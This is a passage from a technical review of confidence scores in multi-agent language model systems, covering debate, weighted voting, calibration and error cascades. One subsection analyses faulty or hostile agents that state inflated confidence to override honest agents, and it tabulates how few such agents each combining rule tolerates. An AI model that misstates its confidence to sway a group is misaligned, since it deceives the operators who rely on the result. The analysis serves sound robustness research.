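Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing such a group into blocs whose members are correlated with each other but not with outsiders. The group finds the best rule within each bloc, then treats each bloc as one voter with a log-odds weight. Copies of one model would form an obvious bloc, although different models can share errors too.

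No set of weights can handle every kind of dependence. In another of their examples, one of three voters is always wrong, nobody knows which, and the other two are usually right. A unanimous verdict must then be wrong, so the best rule follows a two-to-one majority but rejects a unanimous one, which a weighted vote cannot do.

Lin and colleagues describe a method that tests for dependence directly, by checking whether an agent would have voted differently without its neighbours' messages. It discounts votes that would have changed. This should detect agents that copied each other, but not instances of the same model that made the same mistake separately.

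### Scores from different models

The same score can mean different things from different models. In Sánchez's test with only relevant documents, answers scored at 90 or more were right 82.9% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 94.8% for Claude Fable 5. Taken at face value, these provisional figures correspond to log-odds weights of 1.6 and 2.9, so a high score from Fable 5 should count for nearly twice as much. ReConcile rescales every model's scores with the same f, so its weights cannot reflect this difference.

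Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, fit a separate correction to each model's scores. Two agents answer a question, read each other's reasoning once and answer again, which produces four answers, each with its own confidence. The program converts each raw score p to

σ(a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + d)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns log-odds back into a probability. It chooses a, b and d for each model using a small set of questions with known answers. With a = b = 1 and d = 0, the scores stay the same. With a = b = 0.28 and d = 0, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.65 and a score of 0.6 becomes 0.53. The correction can give two models' 95s different values, but it cannot separate two answers that one model scored alike.

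Elahi and colleagues then combine the corrected scores in two ways. In weighted voting, each of the four streams of answers (each agent's first and second answers) has its own learned weight, and the program adds up weight × log-odds for every candidate answer. Scores below 0.5 have negative log-odds, so two agents that choose the same answer at 40% each would lower its total, even on a question with four options, where 40% is better than chance.

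In gated fusion, an agent's second answer replaces its first only if its log-odds have risen by more than a learned threshold. If the two agents' remaining answers agree, the program adds their log-odds. If they differ, it takes the more confident one and subtracts the other's log-odds from the reported confidence. With only two agents, combining log-odds therefore gives the same answer as following the more confident agent, and affects only the group's reported confidence.

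The experiment used 14 open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, in six pairs on each of five benchmarks. The table gives the average change across the benchmarks, in percentage points, relative to the better single agent. Answer quality is a weighted F1 score, which resembles accuracy but combines results across the possible labels. Elahi and colleagues measured the quality of the final confidence by discarding the least confident answers step by step and tracking the accuracy of the rest. The last two methods use stated confidence.

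| Method | Answer quality | Quality of the final confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Debate on every question | −3.6 | −1.8 |
| Debate only when the agents disagree | +1.0 | +1.7 |
| Weighted voting | +1.3 | +3.0 |
| Gated fusion | +1.2 | +4.7 |

The learned weights hardly improved the choice of answer compared with a method in which agents debate only when they disagree. They were more useful for judging which of the group's final answers to trust. The averages also combine very different results across tasks. Weighted voting improved the final confidence by 12.5 points on MMLU but made it worse on both benchmarks that ask what position a text takes on an issue.

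Even with corrected scores, adding log-odds made the group overconfident, because the agents had read each other's reasoning, so their answers were no longer independent. Elahi and colleagues therefore multiply the total by a discount factor, also fitted on questions with known answers. The best factor was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. For gated fusion with stated confidence, the discount lowered the average calibration error from 0.112 to 0.063.

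A shared discount cannot change the verdict because it shrinks both sides by the same factor. In the three-reviewer case, a factor of 0.65 would lower the odds for "wrong" from 4 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1. If the two approving reviewers are copies that make the same mistakes, their side would still have too much weight relative to the critic's.

### Weighting the contents of a review

A score can also weight the separate points in a review. Zhou, Janarthanan and colleagues (2026), in *MAC-AMP*, do this in a system that designs antimicrobial peptides, short chains of amino acids that kill microbes. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Perplexity review the candidates for efficiency, safety, structure and originality. For each aspect, a reviewer writes a comment and attaches up to four tags, each of which rates one criterion, for example as low, medium or high. It also gives each tag a confidence of 1.00, 0.85,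 0.60 or 0.40. The reviewer's score for the aspect is

sum over tags of (weight of the tag) × (confidence in the tag)

A reviewer can therefore be sure of one objection and doubtful about another, which a single score for the whole review would hide.

The system averages the three reviewers' scores and multiplies the result by a factor between 0.6 and 1, which is lower when the reviewers disagree. Suppose two reviewers rate a criterion high with a confidence of 0.60 and the third rates it low with 0.85, the closest available value to 0.9. If a high rating counts as 1 and a low rating as −1, the average is (0.60 + 0.60 − 0.85) / 3 = 0.12. A two-to-one split gives the minimum factor of 0.6, so the final score is 0.07. The two less confident high ratings therefore narrowly outweigh the low one, as they do when the scores are summed.

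The penalty ignores confidence, so it treats a disagreement between two confident reviewers the same as one between two unsure reviewers. It also moves negative averages towards zero, so disagreement would raise a bad candidate's score.

The reviews as a whole seem to help. When Zhou, Janarthanan and colleagues replaced them with a hand-written reward, the predicted toxicity of the peptides rose from 0.154 to 0.448. They also removed individual reviewers and varied the tag weights, but none of their listed tests removes the confidence multiplier, so its contribution is unknown.

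*Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses stated confidence to find the weakest agent in a group. After each task, an agent with confidence c earns c points if the group's final answer is right and 1 − c if it is wrong. The method selects the agent with the lowest total for replacement with a stronger model. In a test on competition mathematics with three agents, it correctly chose which agent to upgrade and, in a second set-up, which to downgrade. Random choices would get both right one time in nine.

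The formula can reward high stated confidence as if it were ability. If the group is right 80% of the time, an agent that always states 0.9 earns 0.74 points per task and one that always states 0.6 earns 0.56, regardless of which gives better answers. If the group is right only 30% of the time, the agent that states 0.6 earns more, with 0.46 points per task compared with 0.34.

### Deciding whether to debate at all

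A program can also use confidence to decide whether a question needs more discussion, which mostly requires telling hard questions from easy ones.

The log-odds total can be used to decide when to stop a debate. Lin and colleagues describe a stopping rule, which they credit to Morandi (2026), that adds up the evidence for the group's current answer after each round. With a 5% limit on the rate of each kind of error, the program accepts the answer once the odds reach 19 to one in its favour, and escalates or abstains once they reach 19 to one against it. The three-reviewer case, at four to one, would go to another round. Shared errors are a problem for this rule too, because later rounds of a debate are not independent evidence.

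Gao and colleagues have a model rate the difficulty of each request instead of rating the answer, and they send only requests that score above a threshold to a group of agents. On a mix of easy and hard mathematics problems, this was 2% more accurate than always using the group and cost half as much.

In *iMAD*, Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026) combine stated confidence with signs of hesitation in the text. They first measured how debate changed the answers of Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GSM8K, debate corrected a wrong answer on 19.1% of the questions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 14.0%, so a program that could avoid the harmful debates would gain far more than one that debated every question.

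Their system asks one agent to answer with reasons, argue for a plausible alternative, and then choose between them and state its confidence in each. A small neural network reads 41 features of the question and response, such as hedging, words of contrast and ease of reading, and produces a number h. The program combines h with the stated confidence c:

p = σ(w₁ ln(c / (1 − c)) + w₂h + b)

It fits w₁, w₂ and b on two datasets not used in the test, and starts a debate if p is below 0.7. The table compares its accuracy with that of DOWN, which starts a debate whenever a confidence score is below 0.8. The last three datasets contain questions about images.

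| Dataset | One agent (%) | Debate on every question (%) | DOWN (%) | iMAD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 76.6 | 81.9 | 79.2 | 82.0 |
| MMLU | 86.8 | 89.5 | 88.3 | 89.2 |
| GSM8K | 71.3 | 76.4 | 72.6 | 84.8 |
| OKVQA | 88.3 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 90.3 |
| VQA-v2 | 77.5 | 81.0 | 78.6 | 81.3 |
| ScienceQA | 86.0 | 89.4 | 87.0 | 90.8 |

iMAD matched or beat constant debate on every dataset except MMLU, with less than half the tokens. Its large lead on GSM8K comes from choosing the right questions. It sent 66% of the agent's wrong answers to debate but only 4% of the right ones.

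The network seems to have learned something about which errors debate can fix, even though its training labels recorded only whether an answer was right. On GSM8K, it sent to debate 85% of the errors that debate would correct and 28% of those it would not. On MedQA, the figures were 60% and 9%. This fits Fan, Yoon and Ji's explanation that an agent with coherent but mistaken reasoning shows little hesitation and is also hard to correct.

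The table's comparison with DOWN does not show how much stated confidence itself contributes. DOWN's threshold of 0.8 worked best in the original experiments on that method, but may not suit this model. iMAD also differs from DOWN in several ways, since it uses a self-critique, the 41 features and a trained network.

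## Do shared scores stop errors from spreading or help them spread?

When agents talk for several rounds, they can count one mistaken review as evidence more than once. Suppose a reviewer wrongly calls a solution faulty and states 70% confidence. A second agent accepts the objection without checking it and repeats it at 80%. A third agent treats the two statements as independent evidence, multiplies the odds (0.7/0.3 × 0.8/0.2, or about 9 to 1) and repeats the objection at 90%. A program that adds the log-odds of all three statements then gets odds of 84 to 1, or almost 99%, even though they all rest on one review that justified at most 70% confidence.

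In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn that agreement among agents can grow stronger at every step even if no agent was very confident to begin with. They call this conformity bias. In one of their invented examples, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K, and the purchasing, production and shipping agents all plan for the larger number. A low confidence score on the forecast might have prompted a check, but an agent that misreads a chart has no particular reason to state a low score.

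The 2023 peer review protocol gives errors few chances to pass from agent to agent, because its reviewers write without seeing one another's reviews and the vote follows a single revision. Errors can spread more easily in debates that run for several rounds.

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* prints a debate in which a claim gains confidence as it passes from one agent to another. Five agents say which phase the Moon is in if it sets at noon, and each scores its confidence from 0 to 10. Two answer waning crescent (scores of 2 and 3), two answer full moon (3 each) and one answers third quarter (2). One of the full-moon agents then switches to third quarter with a score of 8, while still writing that a full moon is possible. Third quarter is correct, so the switch does no harm. But the 8 rests mainly on an argument that the agent that proposed it had scored at 2, and any agent that reads the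 answers in the next round will see two supporters of third quarter, one of them very sure. The scores don't explain the switch, since third quarter had the lowest total of the three answers.

### Errors in recorded debates

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran 7,300 tasks, mostly with groups of three, five or seven agents. In most non-coding tasks, agents answered alone in the first round and then saw the others' answers, confidence scores and explanations. The groups got 3,543 tasks wrong, and a language model labelled what went wrong in the 3,211 of those runs that lasted more than one round. New errors peaked in the second round, when agents first read each other's work. In about a third of the failed runs, the labels include agents agreeing because others agreed, without checking.

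The labels exaggerate how much failed debates differ from successful ones. Pitre and colleagues report premature consensus in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones, but the labelling model was given the outcome only for the failed debates. Changes in the group's answer are more reliable evidence. The table shows the share of all debates in which discussion corrected an initially wrong majority, and the share in which it made an initially correct majority wrong.

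| Question set | Wrong majority corrected (%) | Right majority lost (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA (finance) | 12.8 | 2.0 | +10.8 |
| HotpotQA (several documents) | 24.9 | 4.8 | +20.1 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 13.2 | 1.4 | +11.8 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 56.2 | 0.4 | +55.8 |
| MuSiQue (several documents) | 16.3 | 1.8 | +14.5 |
| Ethics (moral judgements) | 3.3 | 12.3 | −9.0 |

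On five of the six sets, discussion corrected far more answers than it spoiled. The exception was Ethics, where agents have no calculation or document to check. These figures are fairly encouraging for groups that share scores, although Pitre and colleagues emphasise the failures. Some of the corrections may not have involved overcoming an error, because 46% of debates included at least one agent that gave no definite answer and could have committed to one later.

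Agents that were right but outnumbered lost in 13.5% of debates and won in 5.8%. The gap was wider in groups of seven (17.7% and 2.5%) than in groups of three (11.4% and 7.9%). A useful confidence score should help most when the correct agents are outnumbered. Pitre and colleagues did not run the same debates with confidence hidden, so the minority might have done worse without the scores.

### Debate as a count of answers

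Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, give a simple mathematical model of debate without scores. Number the possible answers from 1 to K, and let answer 1 be the right one. Each agent has a positive count aₖ for every answer k, and S is the sum of its counts. The agent gives the right answer with probability

p = a₁ / S

which the model treats as its belief in that answer. After each round, the agent adds 1 to aₖ for every answer k that it hears.

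Suppose two agents each have a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so p is 0.6 for both. With probability 0.6, the first agent hears the right answer from the second and its belief rises to 4/6. Otherwise its belief falls to 3/6. The average is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, which is where it started. The same holds for any number of agents with the same belief:

E[p′ | history] = p

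Here p′ is the belief after the next round, E is the expected value, and the history is everything up to the current round. A sequence with this property is a martingale.

A group's beliefs can still shift within any single debate. Early answers have the most influence because each later answer is added to a larger total, so a few early mistakes can leave the whole group leaning the wrong way. The theorem shows only that, on average, debates that drift towards the right answer balance out those that drift away from it.

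Choi and colleagues tested this on formal logic questions with small Qwen and Llama models. They reran the next round of a debate five times and found that average accuracy was about the same as in the round before. They also ran a longer test, with five rounds of plain debate in which every Qwen2.5-7B agent received every other agent's answers. Accuracy stayed within about one point on four of seven question sets. It fell on the other three, from 77.4% to 72.9% on GSM8K, from 54.0% to 49.4% on arithmetic, and from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic.

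### Adding confidence to the count

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* changes one thing in the model. When an agent hears an answer with confidence w, a number above 0 and at most 1, it adds w to the count for that answer instead of 1. Let W be the total confidence the agent hears in a round, and R the part of it attached to the right answer. Its new belief is

p′ = (a₁ + R) / (S + W)

which is the same as

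p′ = λp + (1 − λ)(R / W), where λ = S / (S + W)

The new belief is therefore a weighted average of the old belief and the right answer's share of the confidence. If that share tends to be larger than p, belief in the right answer should drift upwards.

The theorem assumes that all agents hear each other and have the same belief, and that confidence is positively correlated with correctness. To state the second assumption exactly, let c be 1 if an agent's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then, given the history,

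E[wc] / E[w] ≥ p

with strict inequality at least some of the time. In effect, right answers must have a higher average score than wrong ones. The conclusion is that E[p′ | history] ≥ p, which makes the belief a submartingale: on average it never falls, and sometimes it rises.

The printed proof has a gap. It shows that E[R] / E[W], a ratio of two averages, is at least p, but then uses this ratio as the average of R / W, which is a different quantity. It also treats λ as unrelated to R / W, although both depend on W.

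The gap matters because a small example satisfies the stated assumptions but breaks the conclusion. Two agents each have a count of 1 for the right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so p is 0.5. When an agent is right, it states 1.0 or 0.1 equally often, for an average of 0.55. When it is wrong, it always states 0.5. Right answers therefore have the higher average score, as the theorem requires. The listener's belief in the right answer becomes 2/3 after a right answer at 1.0, 1.1/2.1 after a right answer at 0.1, and 1/2.5 after a wrong answer. Weighted by how often each happens, the average is 0.498, slightly below the starting point of 0.5. Doubling a score less than doubles its effect on the listener, so the scores of 1.0 do not make up for the scores of 0.1.

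The theorem holds under either of two further assumptions. The first is that a program rescales the scores so that W is the same in every round, and the condition holds for the rescaled scores. The proof then works because λ is constant and the average of R / W equals E[R] / W. The second is that, at every cut-off, right answers are at least as likely as wrong ones to score above it. The shortfall in the example is tiny and shrinks as the counts grow, so the theorem is a reasonable guide to what informative scores could do.

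### How much drift to expect

Suppose agents are right 60% of the time, with an average score of 0.9 when they are right and 0.8 when they are wrong. The right answers' share of the confidence is

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 62.8%

If the averages are reversed, the share is 57.1%, and the same procedure pushes the group towards the wrong answer. Confidence weighting therefore amplifies whatever relation exists between score and correctness, whether that relation favours right or wrong answers.

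The amplification is slow. An agent with starting counts of 3 and 2 that receives five such answers moves from 60% to about 61%, and it moves less in each later round because the counts have grown.

Scores near the ceiling barely change the right answers' share of the total weight. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o agents gave right answers an average score of 99.45 and wrong ones 97.20, which raises the right answers' share from 75.1% to about 75.5%. Even that overstates the benefit, because the averages mix easy questions with hard ones. On the questions those agents disagreed about, 36.9% of first answers were right. If the right answers to those questions averaged 98 and the wrong ones 96, weighting by score would raise the share only to 37.4%.

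Real agents also read arguments instead of adding up scores, and they often overreact to those arguments, as the experiments on advice showed. One response is to train agents to state and use confidence better.

### How confidence changes during discussion

The theorem requires its condition to hold in every round, so scores have to stay informative throughout the debate. In the debates of Pitre and colleagues, average confidence rose between the first and last rounds by 5.54 points, to 93.10, when the final answer was right, and by 10.49 points, to 89.34, when it was wrong. These figures imply starting averages of about 87.6 and 78.9, so the gap between right and wrong answers shrank from nearly nine points to less than four.

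Pitre and colleagues read the larger rise as a sign that debate can strengthen commitment to a wrong answer. Part of the difference arises because the wrong debates had more room to rise. They started about 21 points below 100, compared with about 12 for the right ones, and both closed roughly half the distance. Some rise is also reasonable, since it is evidence for an answer when agents reach it separately. Whatever the cause, the final scores are less useful than the first ones. If a program accepted answers scoring 80 or above, the average wrong debate would be just below the threshold at the start and well above it at the end.

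These averages compare whole debates on different questions, so they don't show whether the agents who were right had higher scores than the others in the same debate. Still, they suggest that a program should save the first-round scores, which agents wrote before they could influence one another.

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, found the same rise in confidence in debates, where agreement between the models cannot justify it. Ten models argued assigned sides of policy questions in 60 three-round debates, and after each speech they privately estimated their probability of winning. Exactly one side wins each debate, so well-calibrated estimates should average 50%. The models' estimates averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final estimates were 75% or higher.

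| Debates | Average after opening (%) | Average after closing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, private scores | 72.9 | 83.3 |
| Copies of one model, private scores | 64.1 | 75.2 |
| Copies told that their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 |
| Copies that see each other's scores | 63.5 | 74.2 |

The last row bears most directly on shared scores. If two opposing debaters both state 70%, at least one of them is overconfident, and shared scores make this visible to both. Yet confidence rose by 10.7 points when both sides saw the scores and by 11.1 points when they did not. Both sides finished above 75% in a third of the debates with visible scores, almost the same share as with private scores.

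A debater's chance of winning differs from the chance that a review is correct, and a model told to argue one side may be less willing to concede than a reviewer would be. The experiment still suggests a risk in long exchanges between an author and a critic. If each rewrites its case and raises its score, a third agent will see two very confident messages and have little basis for choosing between them.

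### The effect of the network

A designer can also limit spread by choosing which agents see each other's responses. This did not help much in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, where small models conformed heavily even when each agent saw only two of its nine peers. Across all settings, the rate at which agents adopted their peers' most common answer reached 85.5%. Accuracy was up to 32.3 percentage points lower than it would have been if the vote had chosen the right answer whenever some agent had found it. Any vote loses some right answers this way, so conformity cannot explain the whole gap. But debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as letting each agent revise alone, and its accuracy was the same or lower.

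*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports better results when a program combines the scores. Seven agents judged whether 448 claims from a fact-checking site were true or false. In each round, every agent read its neighbours' verdicts, scores and reasons, then stated its own view. The program then took a weighted vote, giving the agent's own confidence a weight of α and each neighbour's confidence a weight of 1 − α, and used the sign of the result as the agent's verdict.

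The effect of α depends on how many neighbours an agent has. With α at 0.75 and equal confidence, an agent's own answer outweighs those of two neighbours by 0.75 to 0.5, but six neighbours who agree outweigh it by 1.5 to 0.75. The table gives results for GPT-4o, which got 70% of the claims right when working alone.

| Neighbours | Accuracy, α = 0.75 (%) | Accuracy, α = 1 (%) | Accuracy without scores or formula (%) | Rounds to agreement, α = 0.75 |
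|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79 | 78 | 71 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 82 | 80 | 73 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 83 | 82 | 74 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 84 | 83 | 75 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 85 | 80 | 76 | 3.4 |

Han and colleagues found that agents agreed faster and were somewhat more accurate when they had more neighbours. The researchers also found more high-confidence mistakes in the denser networks, and call these "wrong-but-sure" cascades.

With α at 1, the formula gives the neighbours no weight and returns whatever the agent last said. Groups with this setting still agreed even faster, so most of the influence passed through the messages the agents read, not through the formula. They also beat the groups without scores by four to eight points, and the other two models gained one to seven points. If the two set-ups differed only in whether agents stated and saw scores, this is some of the best evidence that visible scores help. It is not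 conclusive, because Han and colleagues report only that their standard errors were below nine points.

They also tested a star, in which six agents report to a hub that decides for the group. When the hub was GPT-3.5, it agreed with 81% of the verdicts from other copies of GPT-3.5 and 69% of those from GPT-4o, although the GPT-4o agents were more often right. Copies tend to make the same mistakes, so the higher agreement need not reflect a bias towards copies, but it limits what better agents can contribute. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) uses a star with a leader and supporters to avoid the symmetry that keeps belief from changing in the model of Choi and colleagues. This helps only if the leader is right more often than its supporters.

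Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, argues that the network has almost no effect in large groups. In 73,080 exchanges, he measured how eight open models with up to nine billion parameters changed their stated probability for a claim after reading a peer's. He then simulated groups of 10,000 agents that followed the update rules he had measured. The network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in where the group ended up. The outcome depended instead on the wording of the messages and on each model's bias, the small amount by which an average exchange raised or lowered its confidence.

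A small bias accumulates over repeated exchanges. If each round adds half a percentage point to the average confidence in a claim, a group that starts at 30% reaches 100% after 140 rounds, whether or not the claim is true. Simulated groups of four of the eight models ended up confident in false claims.

The measurements also undermine the theorems about debate. Both versions of the counting model assume that an agent's new belief is an average of its old belief and what it hears, but Dhayalkar's models sometimes moved away from the peer's belief or ended up more extreme than both the peer's belief and their own old one. For such models, informative scores would not guarantee an upward drift. Real teams have far fewer than 10,000 agents and stop after a few rounds, so a slow bias has less time to affect them, and stronger models may have less of this bias.

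### Agents that claim too much confidence

All of this assumes that agents try to state their confidence honestly. A faulty or hostile agent can state a high number without penalty. How much damage this does depends on the rule for combining answers. Suppose seven agents answer a question. The honest ones all answer correctly and state 0.7, while the faulty ones all give the same wrong answer and state 0.99.

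| Rule | Faulty agents needed to change the result |
|---|---|
| Head count | 4 |
| Summed scores | 3 |
| Log-odds | 2 |
| Highest score | 1 |

The more weight a rule gives to confidence, the fewer dishonest agents it takes to make the result wrong. An unweighted vote is the safest of the four rules because it ignores the scores.

Byzantine fault tolerance is a system's ability to reach agreement when some of its members send false messages. In the classical result, this is possible only if fewer than a third of the members are faulty. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme called CP-WBFT that uses confidence to go beyond this limit. First, each agent adopts the answer of any neighbour with a higher score than its own. The program then chooses the answer with the highest average score, using the number of supporters only to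 break ties. In one example, it chooses the answer of a single agent with a score of 0.80 over an answer shared by two agents with scores of 0.40 and 0.60.

The experiments used groups of seven agents, six of them faulty, with either stated scores or a probe of each model's activations. The tasks were GSM8K mathematics problems and XSTest, a safety test for needless refusals. The table gives the percentage of agents with an acceptable answer before and after the exchange.

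| Task and network | Stated scores | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, all connected | 70.0 → 90.0 | 14.3 → 100 |
| Mathematics, chain | 70.0 → 81.4 | 14.3 → 42.9 |
| Mathematics, star with a faulty centre | 67.1 → 68.6 | 14.3 → 28.6 |
| Safety, all connected | 25.7 → 30.0 | 14.3 → 100 |
| Safety, tree | 20.0 → 8.6 | 14.3 → 57.1 |
| Safety, star with a faulty centre | 17.1 → 4.3 | 14.3 → 28.6 |

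On mathematics, stated scores helped good answers spread. On the safety task, they helped little when all the agents were connected. In two other networks they spread bad answers, as agents with acceptable answers switched to those of more confident neighbours. With the probe, the group's final choice was right every time, even in networks where most agents kept a wrong answer.

The results are much weaker than the comparison with the classical limit suggests. The "malicious" agents are just less capable models: GPT-3.5-turbo in the runs with stated scores and Llama 3 8B in the runs with the probe. In the mathematics test with all agents connected, 70% of the first answers were right, so the six supposedly faulty agents must have been right at least 65% of the time. Each test used only ten problems, which Zheng and colleagues picked because stronger models do well on them and weaker models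 do badly.

In the probe runs, exactly one agent in seven started with the correct answer, which is consistent with the one stronger model being right on every problem and the six weaker ones always being wrong. If so, a signal that only distinguished Llama 3.1 from Llama 3 would have scored 100% without using any information about the answers. The two columns of the table also come from different models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the advantage of a probe over a stated confidence score.

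More importantly, no agent in these tests inflated its score on purpose. Under the scheme's rule, one agent stating 0.99 would override six honest agents at 0.7, just as it does when the highest score wins. A probe would be harder to fool, but it works only on agents that the operator runs.

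## Can calibration or training make the scores useful?

Stated scores are often too high and bunched together, and models differ in how they use the scale. A program can correct the scores after the models write them, or developers can train the models to write better ones. Correction takes fewer resources and works on closed models, but it can only map each stated score to a new value, whereas training can change which answers get high scores.

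### Correcting the scores afterwards

The common corrections need questions with known answers. The model answers them and states its confidence, and a program marks the answers and fits a rule that turns stated scores into observed accuracy. Platt scaling uses a smooth curve:

corrected score = σ(As + B)

Here, s is the stated score as a fraction, σ turns log-odds into a probability, and the program fits A and B to the marked answers. Histogram binning divides the scale into ranges and replaces each score with the share of answers in its range that were right.

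Suppose reviewer X has scored 100 reviews. It gave 60 of them a score of 0.95, and 42 of those were right. It gave the other 40 a score of 0.85, and 20 of those were right. Platt scaling then gives A = 8.47 and B = −7.20. With ranges 0.1 wide, the two methods treat later scores as follows.

| Stated score | After Platt scaling | After histogram binning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
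| 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

When A is positive, Platt scaling preserves the order of X's own scores, so X's AUROC stays the same. Binning can merge different scores, or reverse their order if a higher range happened to contain more mistakes.

Correction can change the order between two models, though. Suppose reviewer Y was right in 90% of the reviews that it scored at 0.85. If X and Y disagree with scores of 0.95 and 0.85, X has the higher raw score, but Y has the higher corrected score, 0.90 to 0.70. This works only with a separate correction for each model. In the 2023 peer review experiment, all three reviewers were copies of one model, so a correction that rises with the raw score would still give the most confident reviewer the highest weight, although it could change the result of a summed vote.

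A correction can improve the choice between two models even if neither model's scores help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If one model is right 80% of the time and the other 70%, whatever scores they state, Platt scaling sets the slope A close to 0 for both. Every score from the first model becomes about 0.80 and every score from the second about 0.70, so a program that follows the higher score will always follow the better model. That may be a good policy, but the team could have adopted it by comparing the two accuracies.

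Platt scaling fits only two parameters, so it can work with fairly little data. Binning estimates accuracy separately for each range of scores, and models rarely state low scores, so the low ranges contain few answers. With ten answers in a range and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error of the estimate is 16 percentage points.

### Debates with corrected scores

Lin and Hooi tried both corrections in a system called ConfMAD, pairing GPT-4o-mini first with Llama 3.1 70B and then with Phi-4. The agents answered separately, then spoke in turn for two rounds. Lin and Hooi tested them on BIGGSM (long arithmetic problems), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks), MMLU and MATH (competition problems). They fitted the corrections on 200 separate questions for BIGGSM and 1,000 for each of the others. The table gives accuracy in percent, with stated scores in the last two columns.

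| Partner and benchmark | Better agent alone | Debate, no scores | Debate, raw scores | Debate, Platt-scaled scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, BIGGSM | 62.8 | 62.1 | 60.8 | 65.5 |
| Llama, BIG-Bench Hard | 71.8 | 73.0 | 76.3 | 76.7 |
| Llama, MMLU | 82.0 | 78.3 | 82.9 | 83.1 |
| Llama, MATH | 60.0 | 69.3 | 73.0 | 72.5 |
| Phi-4, BIGGSM | 76.0 | 69.3 | 70.8 | 73.0 |
| Phi-4, BIG-Bench Hard | 71.8 | 73.8 | 76.0 | 78.1 |
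| Phi-4, MMLU | 78.2 | 80.5 | 82.9 | 83.4 |
| Phi-4, MATH | 73.0 | 75.5 | 78.4 | 78.4 |

Average accuracy was 72.7% without scores, 75.1% with raw scores and 76.3% with Platt-scaled scores. Nearly all of the extra 1.2 points from Platt scaling came from BIGGSM and from Phi-4 on BIG-Bench Hard. Histogram binning averaged 74.1%, which is worse than using raw scores. Lin and Hooi suspect that it lowered some scores too far.

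Debate did not always beat the better agent working alone. On MMLU, Llama alone was more accurate than the pair debating without scores, and only 1.1 points less accurate than the pair debating with Platt-scaled scores. On BIGGSM, Phi-4 alone beat every version of the debate.

The corrections also worked less well by the end of the debate. Lin and Hooi fitted them to first-round answers, before the agents had influenced each other. In the final round, the average calibration error was 23 points for both raw and binned scores, and 9.5 for Platt-scaled ones. For the pair that included Llama on BIGGSM, it was still 22.6 after Platt scaling.

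Agents that saw scores agreed more often. With Llama on MMLU, the share of debates that ended in agreement rose by around 11%. Lin and Hooi count "corrections", cases where the final answer is right although at least one agent started out wrong. Platt-scaled stated scores raised this count from 131 to 164 on the same benchmark, and from 1,315 to 1,508 over all eight rows. The count does not subtract answers that went from right to wrong during the debate, and it includes cases where one agent was right throughout and the program picked that agent at the end.

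### Separating the scores from the final choice

Accuracy in Lin and Hooi's experiments could have risen even if the scores had no effect on the debate, because the scores also changed how the final answer was chosen. Without scores, Lin and Hooi took a majority vote and broke ties at random. With two agents, every remaining disagreement is a tie, so the answer was chosen at random whenever they still disagreed. With scores, the program took the more confident agent's answer.

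The agents' separate accuracies help resolve this because they do not depend on the final choice. The table shows them for the pair with Llama on MMLU.

| Setting | GPT-4o-mini (%) | Llama (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 76.3 | 82.0 |
| After debate without scores | 79.8 | 76.7 |
| After debate with Platt-scaled stated scores | 81.0 | 83.1 |

Random tie-breaking should give the average of the two agents' accuracies. Without scores, that average is 78.25%, which matches the reported 78.3%. With scores, the average is about 82.1%, and the program's final choices were 83.1% accurate. So nearly four of the five points gained came from the agents' own answers, and the new tie-breaking rule added about one. In all eight rows of the earlier table, both agents were more accurate at the end with Platt-scaled scores, by 3.3 points on average.

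On MMLU, the largest change was that Llama's accuracy no longer fell when it debated its weaker partner. Without confidence scores, debating had lowered its accuracy by more than five points.

The improvement may still not come from the scores, because only the prompt with scores told agents to recheck doubtful answers. That instruction may catch more errors even if the scores are uninformative.

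The win rates make it a serious possibility that the agents gained mainly from something other than following informative scores. Lin and Hooi's main table gives win rates only for token-probability scores, but an appendix adds them for stated scores. With Llama on MMLU, raw stated scores favoured the right agent in 47.5% of first-round disagreements, slightly worse than chance. Platt scaling raised this win rate to 69.4%, but debate accuracy rose only from 82.9% to 83.1%. With Llama on MATH, the win rate rose from 42.1% to 71.6% while accuracy fell by half a percentage point. If the agents had gained mainly by following informative scores, debates using the raw scores should have been much less accurate than those using the scaled scores.

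Lin and Hooi attribute the MATH result to frequent ties, which the win rate leaves out. On MMLU, the win rate of the raw scores had reached 66% after one exchange, so the scores were more informative by the time they could affect the final choice. But the experiment has no control with the same prompt and shuffled scores, which would have been a much better test.

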